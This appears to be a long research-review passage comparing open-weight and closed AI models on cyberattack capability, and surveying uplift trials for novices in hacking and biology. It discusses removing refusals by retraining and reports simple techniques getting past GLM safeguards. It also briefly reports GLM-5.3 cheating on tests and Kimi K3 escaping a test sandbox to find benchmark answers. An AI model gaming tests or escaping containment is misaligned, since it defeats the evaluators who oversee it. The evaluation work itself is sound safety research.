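Because users who control the weights can remove refusals, CAISI treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports an extreme example from the company's own tests, in which gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained the model, it scored above the estimated human expert level of about 20%.

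Refusal scores are still somewhat relevant to a novice who uses a model exactly as downloaded, but some models have weak refusals to begin with. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and never got past those of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so an independent repetition would be useful.

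### Short tasks and simulated networks

Capability tests measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open and closed models on both.

The first kind consists of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. AISI rates 18 as suitable for a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, and 25 for someone with one to three years of security experience. Another 19 need three to ten years of experience, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched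 a closed model released five months before it.

The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's range *The Last Ones* imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was not among the best at hacking when it came out.

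AISI estimated from these comparisons that open models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gives less weight to the cyber ranges because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. The number of steps a model completes on a range also doesn't show whether it stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it was bad at following a long plan.

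The open models were cheaper to use. A full-length attempt on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far in the attack. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices for hosted use, so they do not show what a person would spend on hardware and electricity to run the open models locally.

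### Kimi K3 and complete exploits

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, was clearly better at hacking but still far behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on *The Last Ones* and ExploitBench, a public test containing 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs.

ExploitBench gives partial credit. A model earns some points for crashing the browser's software and the most for making it run any code the attacker chooses, which can give the attacker control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 earned all its points in the earlier stages and produced no complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while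 the most capable models produced one for 20 flaws on average.

On the range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have averaged about 15. For an offender who can keep trying, the one success may matter more than the average. The two most reliable closed models completed the range in six and seven out of ten attempts.

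The American models ran with their providers' outer safeguards switched off, and Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The results therefore measure a difference in ability. The difference in what an offender could get would be smaller if the hosted models refused or their providers blocked the work.

In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran Kimi K3 on its own machines and found it to be the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly tested model, open or closed, had solved one by the end of 2025. Kimi K3 solved none of a harder set that uses real software. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long tasks than to a lack of security knowledge.

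GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August, can write complete browser exploits. In experiments reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), it used published fixes to write exploits for six recent versions of Firefox before users had received the fixes. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing. This result shows that Kimi K3's zero out of 41 in July doesn't apply to open-weight models in general. It doesn't show how the two models compare, because Kimi K3 was tested on Chrome rather than Firefox.

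### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

By December, an open-weight model had caught up with a closed model from June on network attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Moonshot's latest model as the first with open weights to reach that level. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) gives the results for each of the three new ranges.

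| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing Life: a small company network with antivirus software, attacked from inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Completed 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: a better-protected version, attacked from outside | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none of 10; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy: a hardened network with no planted way in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

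A difference of three successes to two does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the better model. The zeros are not conclusive either, because a model that could complete Zero Energy in one attempt out of ten would still fail twelve times in a row about 28% of the time. OpenAI's closed models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed that range in every finished run, so the best closed models remain well ahead.

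Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that AISI did not have to alter it. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 and had to disable the model's safeguards for the comparison. For an offender, the two models therefore differ much more in access than in ability.

Each successful attack cost about $42, a figure that appears to exclude failed attempts. If all ten attempts on the first range cost that much, the total would be $420, or $140 for each of the three successes. That is still far less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost.

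### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates a slightly longer lag in hacking than AISI does. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) combined cyber tests into an index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released about four and a half months after Mythos 5. The Epoch and AISI estimates use different tests and models, and together they suggest a lag of roughly half a year.

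The choice of tests can considerably affect the estimated gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and argues that the public ones understate the general gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside companies that may run them badly.

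Open models can become more dangerous while staying the same number of months behind closed ones. Closed models made some of their largest recorded gains in hacking in the spring of 2026, and open models reproduced part of those gains within the usual delay. AISI reports that the gap has broadly held while the ability available to anyone has risen. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's best closed models during 2027, according to Martin.

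CAISI reports ability on a points scale instead of in months. It combines results from several benchmarks with a statistical method that allows for some tasks being harder than others. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

A model with a 50% chance has odds of 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 1. With 400 more points its odds are 10, meaning ten successes for every failure, and its chance is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. The same gain has a much smaller effect on tasks that were nearly hopeless or nearly certain:

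| Chance of success before | Chance after a gain of 400 points |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

The scale is useful for comparing models that were given different tests, but its reliability depends on the data. The institutes placed Kimi K3 using ExploitBench alone, so its position is more uncertain than those of other models. The tasks are also laboratory exercises, so ten times the odds does not mean ten times as many successful crimes.

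### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI investigated how dangerous the model could become if an attacker retrained it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. Such an attacker could retrain a model like gpt-oss but could not build one from scratch. Acting as this attacker, OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology or hacking. It did not publish these versions.

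In biology, OpenAI compared the retrained model with three other open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3. Retraining improved the scores substantially. The retrained model was generally the best of the open ones, though often by a small margin, and scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's internal tests.

Retraining made almost no difference to the model's hacking ability. The retrained model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions, but the gain was within the margin of error and left it below o3. No model, including o3, succeeded on any of the five simulated networks without hints from the testers. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals could not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as wasting time, mishandling tools and abandoning promising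 approaches too early.

OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many tries, but doing so against a live system would risk attracting attention.

These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The company had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level in both fields, and it concluded that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already use. The decision also depended on likely threats and available safeguards.

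The conclusion is less well supported for hacking than for biology, because gpt-oss was compared only with o3 on hacking. An offender who wanted to avoid relying on a provider would have had to choose among open models. CAISI later assessed gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model that was already available when gpt-oss came out. On a benchmark of competition puzzles, gpt-oss scored 49.5 and R1-0528 scored 35.5. On a benchmark of known software flaws, they scored 42.2 and 36.0. So gpt-oss was no better at hacking than the best hosted models, but it was probably better than at least one leading open model.

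OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open models, so in biology it compared the worst version of gpt-oss with milder versions of its competitors, which would exaggerate what gpt-oss added. But it used simple supporting software and fairly small collections of training data, and more elaborate efforts might have produced a more dangerous model. The study also assumes an attacker far more capable than a novice, who would benefit from such retraining only if somebody else did it and shared the result.

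### Filtering out hacking data

OpenAI also tried filtering the training text of gpt-oss, with no clear effect. It cut several collections of biology data roughly in half, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. This is a weak test of filtering, since a model can still learn a lot from the remaining half.

Moonshot tried more directly to reduce its model's hacking ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting flaws as training went on, and traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in a later stage. For the version it published, Moonshot removed security-related data from both but kept ordinary programming. It then gave this version and the one trained with the security data an internal test of writing exploits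 for recently disclosed flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's results for two other models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which put it behind an existing open model instead of ahead of it. That fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. But without filtering, the new training would have raised the success rate by about 57 percentage points over Kimi K3, and filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain. General programming practice may teach much of what an exploit writer needs.

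AISI's December result makes the filtering look less successful. AISI tested the published model, with the hacking data already removed, and it still matched the best closed models as of June on network attacks. If AISI is right that no open-weight model had reached this level before, Kimi K3.1 Pro extended what freely available models can do in network attacks, whatever its rank on Moonshot's exploit test.

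Together, the two results show that this amount of filtering left a highly capable model. They do not show how much the filtering reduced its ability to attack networks, because AISI had no unfiltered copy to compare it with and did not test exploit writing. Measuring the effect would require testing both versions on network attacks and exploit writing. Moonshot AI also applied the filter only to the later training, since its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes the model as a further-trained Kimi K3. A more thorough filter applied from the beginning might work better, but it might also make the model less useful to programmers.

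Neither organisation reported whether an attacker could restore the lost ability by retraining the published model on hacking data. For an open model, that question matters more than the 9.5-point drop, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can try the retraining.

### Defenders, cheating and model size

A cyber range is easier to attack successfully than a well-defended company. *The Last Ones* has a deliberate route for the attacker, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The Doing Life ranges add antivirus software but still have no defenders who respond. These gaps seriously limit what the results can show about the threat to a bank. They matter less for a small firm with no security staff, which is also a more likely target for an unskilled offender.

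Other features of the tests could make open models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated them because it did not tune its set-up for each model. A criminal group that worked with one model for months might get better results. Poor hosting could also lower a model's scores, but CAISI avoided this by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on servers it rented.

Cheating can distort results the other way. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular caught the model breaking its instructions during tests. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped from an isolated test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A model that finds the answer instead of exploiting the flaw gets a score that overstates its hacking ability, unless the testers check how it succeeded. Escaping a test environment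 is also a worrying skill, but it is not the one the score is meant to measure.

None of the leading open models in these tests fits on a home computer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the general performance of frontier models within a year. If that also holds for hacking, a home computer might run a model as capable as Mythos 5 by the middle of 2027, though it could be slow. In December, AISI allowed up to 200 million tokens, or fragments of text, for each attempt. A computer that processed 1,000 tokens a second would take more than two days to use them all.

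### Autonomous attacks and help for novices

Capability tests measure what a model does alone, but most people who want malware would work with the model, so the tests may not predict whether they would succeed. Kimi K3 did not write a complete exploit for Chrome, but a keylogger does not need one, and much older open models could write at least the main parts of a keylogger. A novice might also get past an obstacle that stopped the model, for example by looking up an error message. AISI's list of skills for its short tasks does not include writing ransomware or information stealers, so results on those tasks are only indirect evidence about malware.

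The user's skill still matters even if a model can complete a whole attack, because a novice would have to arrange what experts provided in these tests. The experts supplied the software that let the model operate a computer, gave it security tools and chose the target. On *The Last Ones* and the basic Doing Life range, they also gave it a foothold inside the network.

### Forgery and scam scripts

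No comparable series of tests exists for forged documents or scam scripts. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers hacking, programming, science and mathematics, as well as the model's refusals of hacking and biology requests. OpenAI's worst-case study covered only biology and hacking. The company's safety framework tracks those two risks and AI that improves itself, but not fraud.

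One likely reason is that developers concentrate on risks of severe harm, and a forged payslip does much less damage than an epidemic or an attack on a power grid. Scam scripts are also harder to score than exploits, because a computer can check whether an exploit worked but testing a script requires seeing whether it deceives people. Researchers could still measure any lag between open and hosted models by asking models of different ages for the same harmless sales or fundraising messages and comparing how people respond when they don't know which model wrote them.

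Such a test might find that the lag matters little for scams. In the British experiments on political opinions, a model small enough to run on a laptop shifted people's views about two thirds as much as GPT-4o did. The recipient of a short email or an official-looking letter may not notice the difference between this year's best model and last year's.

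## Trials with unskilled people

Researchers test whether a model helps people who know nothing about hacking by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and comparing what the two halves achieve. RAND's trial, with 157 participants, mostly found no clear effect, while a smaller trial found that novices got nearly one step further with the model. Much of the difference between these results may come from how the researchers ran the trials and what they counted.

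### How a randomised trial works

Researchers first have to decide who counts as unskilled. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, describes an Amazon trial on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that set upper and lower limits on volunteers' expertise. Volunteers for the biology part, for example, needed at least one college course in the life sciences but could not have completed a major or minor in them. A trial with no upper limit may measure what a model does for people who are already skilled, while most volunteers in a trial with no lower limit may get nowhere with or without the model.

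The volunteers in these trials are stand-ins for offenders. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says a truly representative sample is probably impossible and recommends recording each participant's background. People also differ in how well they use AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials. One expected that someone who had never used a chatbot would gain little from it but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. Some researchers therefore train all participants first or group them by skill level.

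Researchers then have to choose at random who gets the model. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents in a hacking competition with 958 that did not. Experienced teams did better with AI, and less-skilled teams did worse. But nobody had assigned the teams at random, so the less-skilled teams with AI may have been weaker to begin with. Random assignment leaves such differences to chance, and chance differences tend to be smaller in larger groups.

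It is hard to keep the control group from using AI. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected more cheating than in drug trials, because control groups there can rarely get the drug. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the computers they provided. Only 4 of the 76 people in their control group later reported using AI for the study.

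Participants know whether they have a model, and those who do may work longer because they are confident in it. Researchers can still keep scorers from knowing which group produced each result. Hong and colleagues did this by mixing the two groups' samples before scoring.

A hosted model can also change during a trial. Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. A locally run model avoids this problem because its weights stay the same unless the user replaces them.

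Trials also need a time limit, which most offenders do not have. A novice who needs three days for a task will fail an eight-hour trial even if the model is helping. Researchers can reduce this problem by dividing the task into steps and recording how far each person got. They then have to decide, preferably before they see the data, whether the main result will be the number of tasks completed or the number of steps completed.

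### Margins of error

A trial's result is an estimate, and researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval around it. If they repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. When the interval for a difference includes zero, the result is statistically insignificant, which means it is compatible with no effect but may also be compatible with a large one.

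For a difference between two success rates, the approximate margin on either side is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n₀)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares who succeed with and without the model, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the two groups. Suppose that 20% of a control group and 38% of the group with a model complete a task, a gain of 18 percentage points:

| People in each group | Margin | 95% interval for the gain |
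| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | ±28 points | −10 to 46 |
| 40 | ±19 points | −1 to 37 |
| 80 | ±14 points | 4 to 32 |
| 160 | ±10 points | 8 to 28 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With two groups of 55, the margin in this example would be about 17 points, so a trial of that size could only just distinguish an 18-point gain from no gain.

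### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an early experiment from June 2023 in which people with varying technical experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines and existing online material.

Meta ran a larger experiment before it published Llama 3 405B in 2024. It recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. Everyone first attempted a hacking challenge with the internet alone, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and the model. Meta found no significant gain from the model for either group.

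Because everyone used the model second, practice could have made it look more helpful than it was, and tiredness or a harder second challenge could have hidden a benefit. Meta's employees may also have been more comfortable with computers than most novices. The experiment is unusual because it tested an open-weight model, though that model has 405 billion weights and is far too big for a home computer. Models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones.

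### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the result in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges that involved networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. About half had access to AI tools and the rest worked without them. The models were all hosted and included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

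The challenges formed three attack chains, each imitating an attack from beginning to end. RAND separated novices from participants with more technical experience.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from AI in completing the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
| Speed of those who finished a challenge, with AI compared with without | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
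| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

The estimated gains in completing the chains were generally not statistically significant, probably because the groups were small. If half of the participants were novices, each novice group would have had about 39 people, and an 18-point gain could easily have a margin of error of about 20 points. The 13-point difference between novices and technical participants is even less certain because it combines the errors of two estimates. RAND therefore calls it limited evidence that AI helps novices more.

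Even so, a true gain of 18 percentage points would matter. If 1,000 novices attempted something as hard as the easiest chain, 180 more would succeed. The trial was too small to establish or rule out such a gain.

The harder chains revealed little about uplift because almost everyone in both groups failed to complete them. Partial progress can still show whether a model brought people closer to success. RAND examined it and found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. It calls this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gives people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of novices learning through hacking exercises, similarly found that AI agents made it easier for novices to begin by giving them a structured orientation.

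A better start could lead more people to attempt an attack, though it doesn't ensure that they complete one. Some would-be offenders may give up on the first evening because they don't understand what they are looking at. If a model helps them continue for a week, a trial that ends within a day would miss any later successes.

The speed results are hard to interpret because they were not statistically significant and include only people who finished. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have failed, their times would make the group with AI look slower than it should. If only a few novices finished without AI, one unusually slow person among them could make that group look slower than it should.

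Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured how much hosted models helped people with safeguards in place, which may be less than the same models could have helped without them.

The results also went out of date quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents, which operate a computer themselves instead of advising a person. The human participants had worked with chatbots and had been given eight hours. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost no participant had solved. The models cost less than $20 in total to use.

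RAND concludes that anyone who can install such an agent could now solve these challenges. This is plausible because the researchers gave the agents no meaningful hacking knowledge and intervened only to deal with stuck processes. But they did not ask novices to install and supervise the agents, and the targets had no defenders. The follow-up therefore tested the agents' capability, and its results are a strong reason to repeat the trial.

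### The *Script Kiddie Uplift* trial

"Script kiddies" is a mocking name for attackers who rely on other people's programs. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) says that they understood neither computers nor security, and that the number of potential attackers rose once hacking tools became widespread.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues (2026) tested whether code from mid-2025 language models helps unskilled people get further. Their 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks that experts had divided into steps. The novices used model-written code in some attempts and only the internet in others.

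Novices with the code completed an average of 0.88 more steps, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 1.71. The interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant, but the true gain could be anywhere from a small fraction of a step to nearly two steps. One extra step is also a large advance in a task with four steps, but may not be in a task with twelve.

The group with code also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, that group would do better in at least seven tasks about 3.5% of the time. This supports the main result but isn't separate evidence, because it comes from the same attempts.

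A second analysis was inconclusive. Che and colleagues calculated an effect size for each of the eight tasks and combined them into a "common-language effect size" of 0.59. This means that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it about 59% of the time. No effect would give 50%. The interval runs from 46% to 72%, so the data are compatible with the code hindering people slightly or helping them considerably.

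The two analyses do not contradict each other. The average gain in steps is based on all 101 attempts, while the second analysis combines only eight tasks, which Che and colleagues give as the reason for its uncertainty. The 101 attempts also provide less information than attempts by 101 different people would, because a person who does well on one task is likely to do well on the next.

Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of their gap to the top performers. This fits RAND's larger estimate for novices, but some of the gain may not have come from the code. If the researchers ranked people by their results without it, some would have ranked low because of bad luck and would probably have improved on their next attempt anyway.

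### Why the two trials reached different results

Both trials used models from 2025 and found more evidence of partial progress than of completed attacks. RAND's main finding concerned whole attack chains, whereas Che and colleagues counted steps in shorter tasks suited to novices. An invented example shows how much this difference in measurement can matter. Suppose people must complete a task's six steps in order. Each step has a 50% chance of success without a model and 70% with one, and 40 people attempt the task under each condition.

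| Measure | Without the model | With the model | Gain | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all six steps | 2% | 12% | 10 points | −1 to 21 points |
| Average steps completed | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 steps | 0.3 to 1.8 steps |

The model gives the same help in both rows, but a researcher would report a clear effect when counting steps and no significant effect when counting completed tasks.

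The number of completed attacks is closer to what the public cares about, because a half-finished break-in harms no one if the victim loses nothing until the last step. The number of completed steps is a better early warning, since a slightly stronger model may help people finish the rest. But completing one more step helps an offender little if nearly everyone fails at the next one.

The trials also offered different kinds of help. RAND's participants had to ask a chatbot for what they needed, understand its answers and deal with refusals, while Che and colleagues' trial focused on the value of model-written code. A novice who doesn't know what to ask for could benefit greatly from finished code but very little from a chatbot.

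The result can also depend on the baseline. Che and colleagues compared the code with the internet alone, and RAND compared access to AI with no access. Neither comparison shows what AI would add for someone who already had a working criminal tool.

A larger sample would narrow the intervals but would not remove these differences. RAND had about four times as many participants as Che and colleagues, but it studied a rarer outcome and divided people by skill. Che and colleagues got more data from each person by using several tasks and a finer scale. Their positive result and RAND's mostly statistically insignificant ones are therefore compatible with 2025 chatbots helping novices modestly, but seldom enough to complete an attack.

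### Written and practical tasks in biology

Two biology studies published in February 2026 show even more clearly that a trial's result can depend on what it measures. Scale Labs, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, gave novices tasks to complete at a computer. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt practical tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus. Both studies compared access to language models and the internet with access to the internet alone.

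| | Tasks at a computer | Core laboratory tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | Share of correct answers | Share of people who completed all the core tasks |
| Internet alone | 5% | 6.6% |
| With language models | 17% | 5.2% |
| Ratio | 4.16 | 0.79 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports that 5% and 17% of answers on the computer tasks were correct, so most were still wrong after a fourfold gain. The ratio of those percentages is only 3.4, so the figure of 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks.

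In the laboratory, 4 of 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without them. Novices' written answers may have overstated their hands-on ability. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because physical skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

But other measures in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues favoured the group with language models. In that group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55% of those without language models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%. That difference was significant, although dropping people after randomisation can make the groups less comparable. The group with language models was also ahead on 21 of the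 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the other group to complete the core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Researchers usually aim for at least an 80% chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

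Bad advice from the models explains part of the weak result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed one of the laboratory tasks, which began with a choice that participants could work out entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with language models as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used a combination and method that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%. The models' mistakes therefore made the laboratory work look harder than it was, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

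Malware resembles the computer tasks more than the laboratory ones, because a novice needs no manual skill to run it. The poor laboratory result is therefore weak evidence that models will not help with malware. That result is more relevant to forged identity cards, which someone has to make physically, and to any crime where the hard part is dealing with people or money.

### What applies to a locally run model

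Unlike local models, the hosted models in these trials refused some requests, which probably reduced the help they gave. But they were also stronger than the models most people could run at home at the time, which increased that help.

Removing refusals might have saved RAND's participants some time, but the biology studies suggest it would not have been enough by itself. Scale Labs found that refusals did little to keep novices from the information they needed. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety filters that providers normally add, and still found no significant gain in completing the core tasks.

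A weaker model is a particular problem for novices because they cannot easily recognise its mistakes. A beginner may spend hours trying to run a suggested command that an experienced programmer might immediately see makes no sense. Using the models more does not necessarily help either. In the laboratory trial, people who used them more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

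Open models probably reached the level of RAND's chatbots by early 2026, given the lag of four to seven months that AISI found in hacking. Models that run on home computers reached it later in 2026 if they trail the frontier by about a year, as Epoch AI found for general performance. RAND's results may therefore be a reasonable first estimate of how much a good home model can now help a novice, leaving aside refusals and the difficulty of setting it up.

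The follow-up with agents is more worrying for local use. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched early-2026 closed models on AISI's short hacking tasks, so it might also solve many of RAND's challenges. But a novice would have to rent hardware to run it.

A recent trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing a local model and to giving the control group ready-made tools. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of testing networks for weaknesses and paired them by level of experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, worked with an AI agent for eight hours, and the other worked without AI. Everyone had a computer with standard security-testing tools. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model that the participants used through an online service.

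| Result | With the agent | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score for weaknesses found | 66 | 27 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| People who got into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, a highly significant result, so ready-made tools did not make the model redundant. Using the model cost about $7.50 per person on average, which suggests that an open-weight model can now provide substantial help cheaply.

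The participants were not novices, however. Only one person in each group was at the lowest of the four experience levels, and even that level required practical work on testing projects. When Yu and colleagues let the agent work alone, it scored 76 but did not get into the internal network. Thirteen people using the same agent got in, often after directing it towards a more promising target or telling it to continue. A beginner might not know when to intervene. But the agent was tested alone only once, and RAND's agents succeeded on different challenges with almost no human help.

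The control group had legitimate tools, which are probably an easier baseline to beat than a rented ransomware service or a leaked criminal kit. None of these trials included such a service or kit, and none had participants run a model on their own computers.

Researchers could give novices a harmless imitation of a criminal kit on an isolated network, which would avoid buying one from criminals, and give some groups a local or hosted model as well. The difference between the local and hosted groups would probably be small, so detecting it would take many people. If 40% of one group and 50% of the other succeeded, researchers would need about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Each group would then be more than twice the size of RAND's whole trial.

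## What offenders have been seen to use

Offenders choose their own tools, unlike volunteers in a trial, who use what the researchers give them. Researchers have looked for evidence of those choices on websites where people share models, in criminal forums and in files that offenders left exposed online. Models altered so that they no longer refuse requests are easy to find, but there is little evidence that offenders run them on their own computers.

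### How many modified models there are

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) classified 11,598 AI models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing website, as uncensored. The site held about 700,000 models by June 2024. Installing one takes at least ten minutes, so checking them all for safeguards on a single machine would take more than 13 years. Instead, the researchers inferred from related models whether a model was likely to have safeguards, since a model's page often states which earlier model and data it came from. They started with 1,218 models known to have no safeguards and mapped 17,104 in all.

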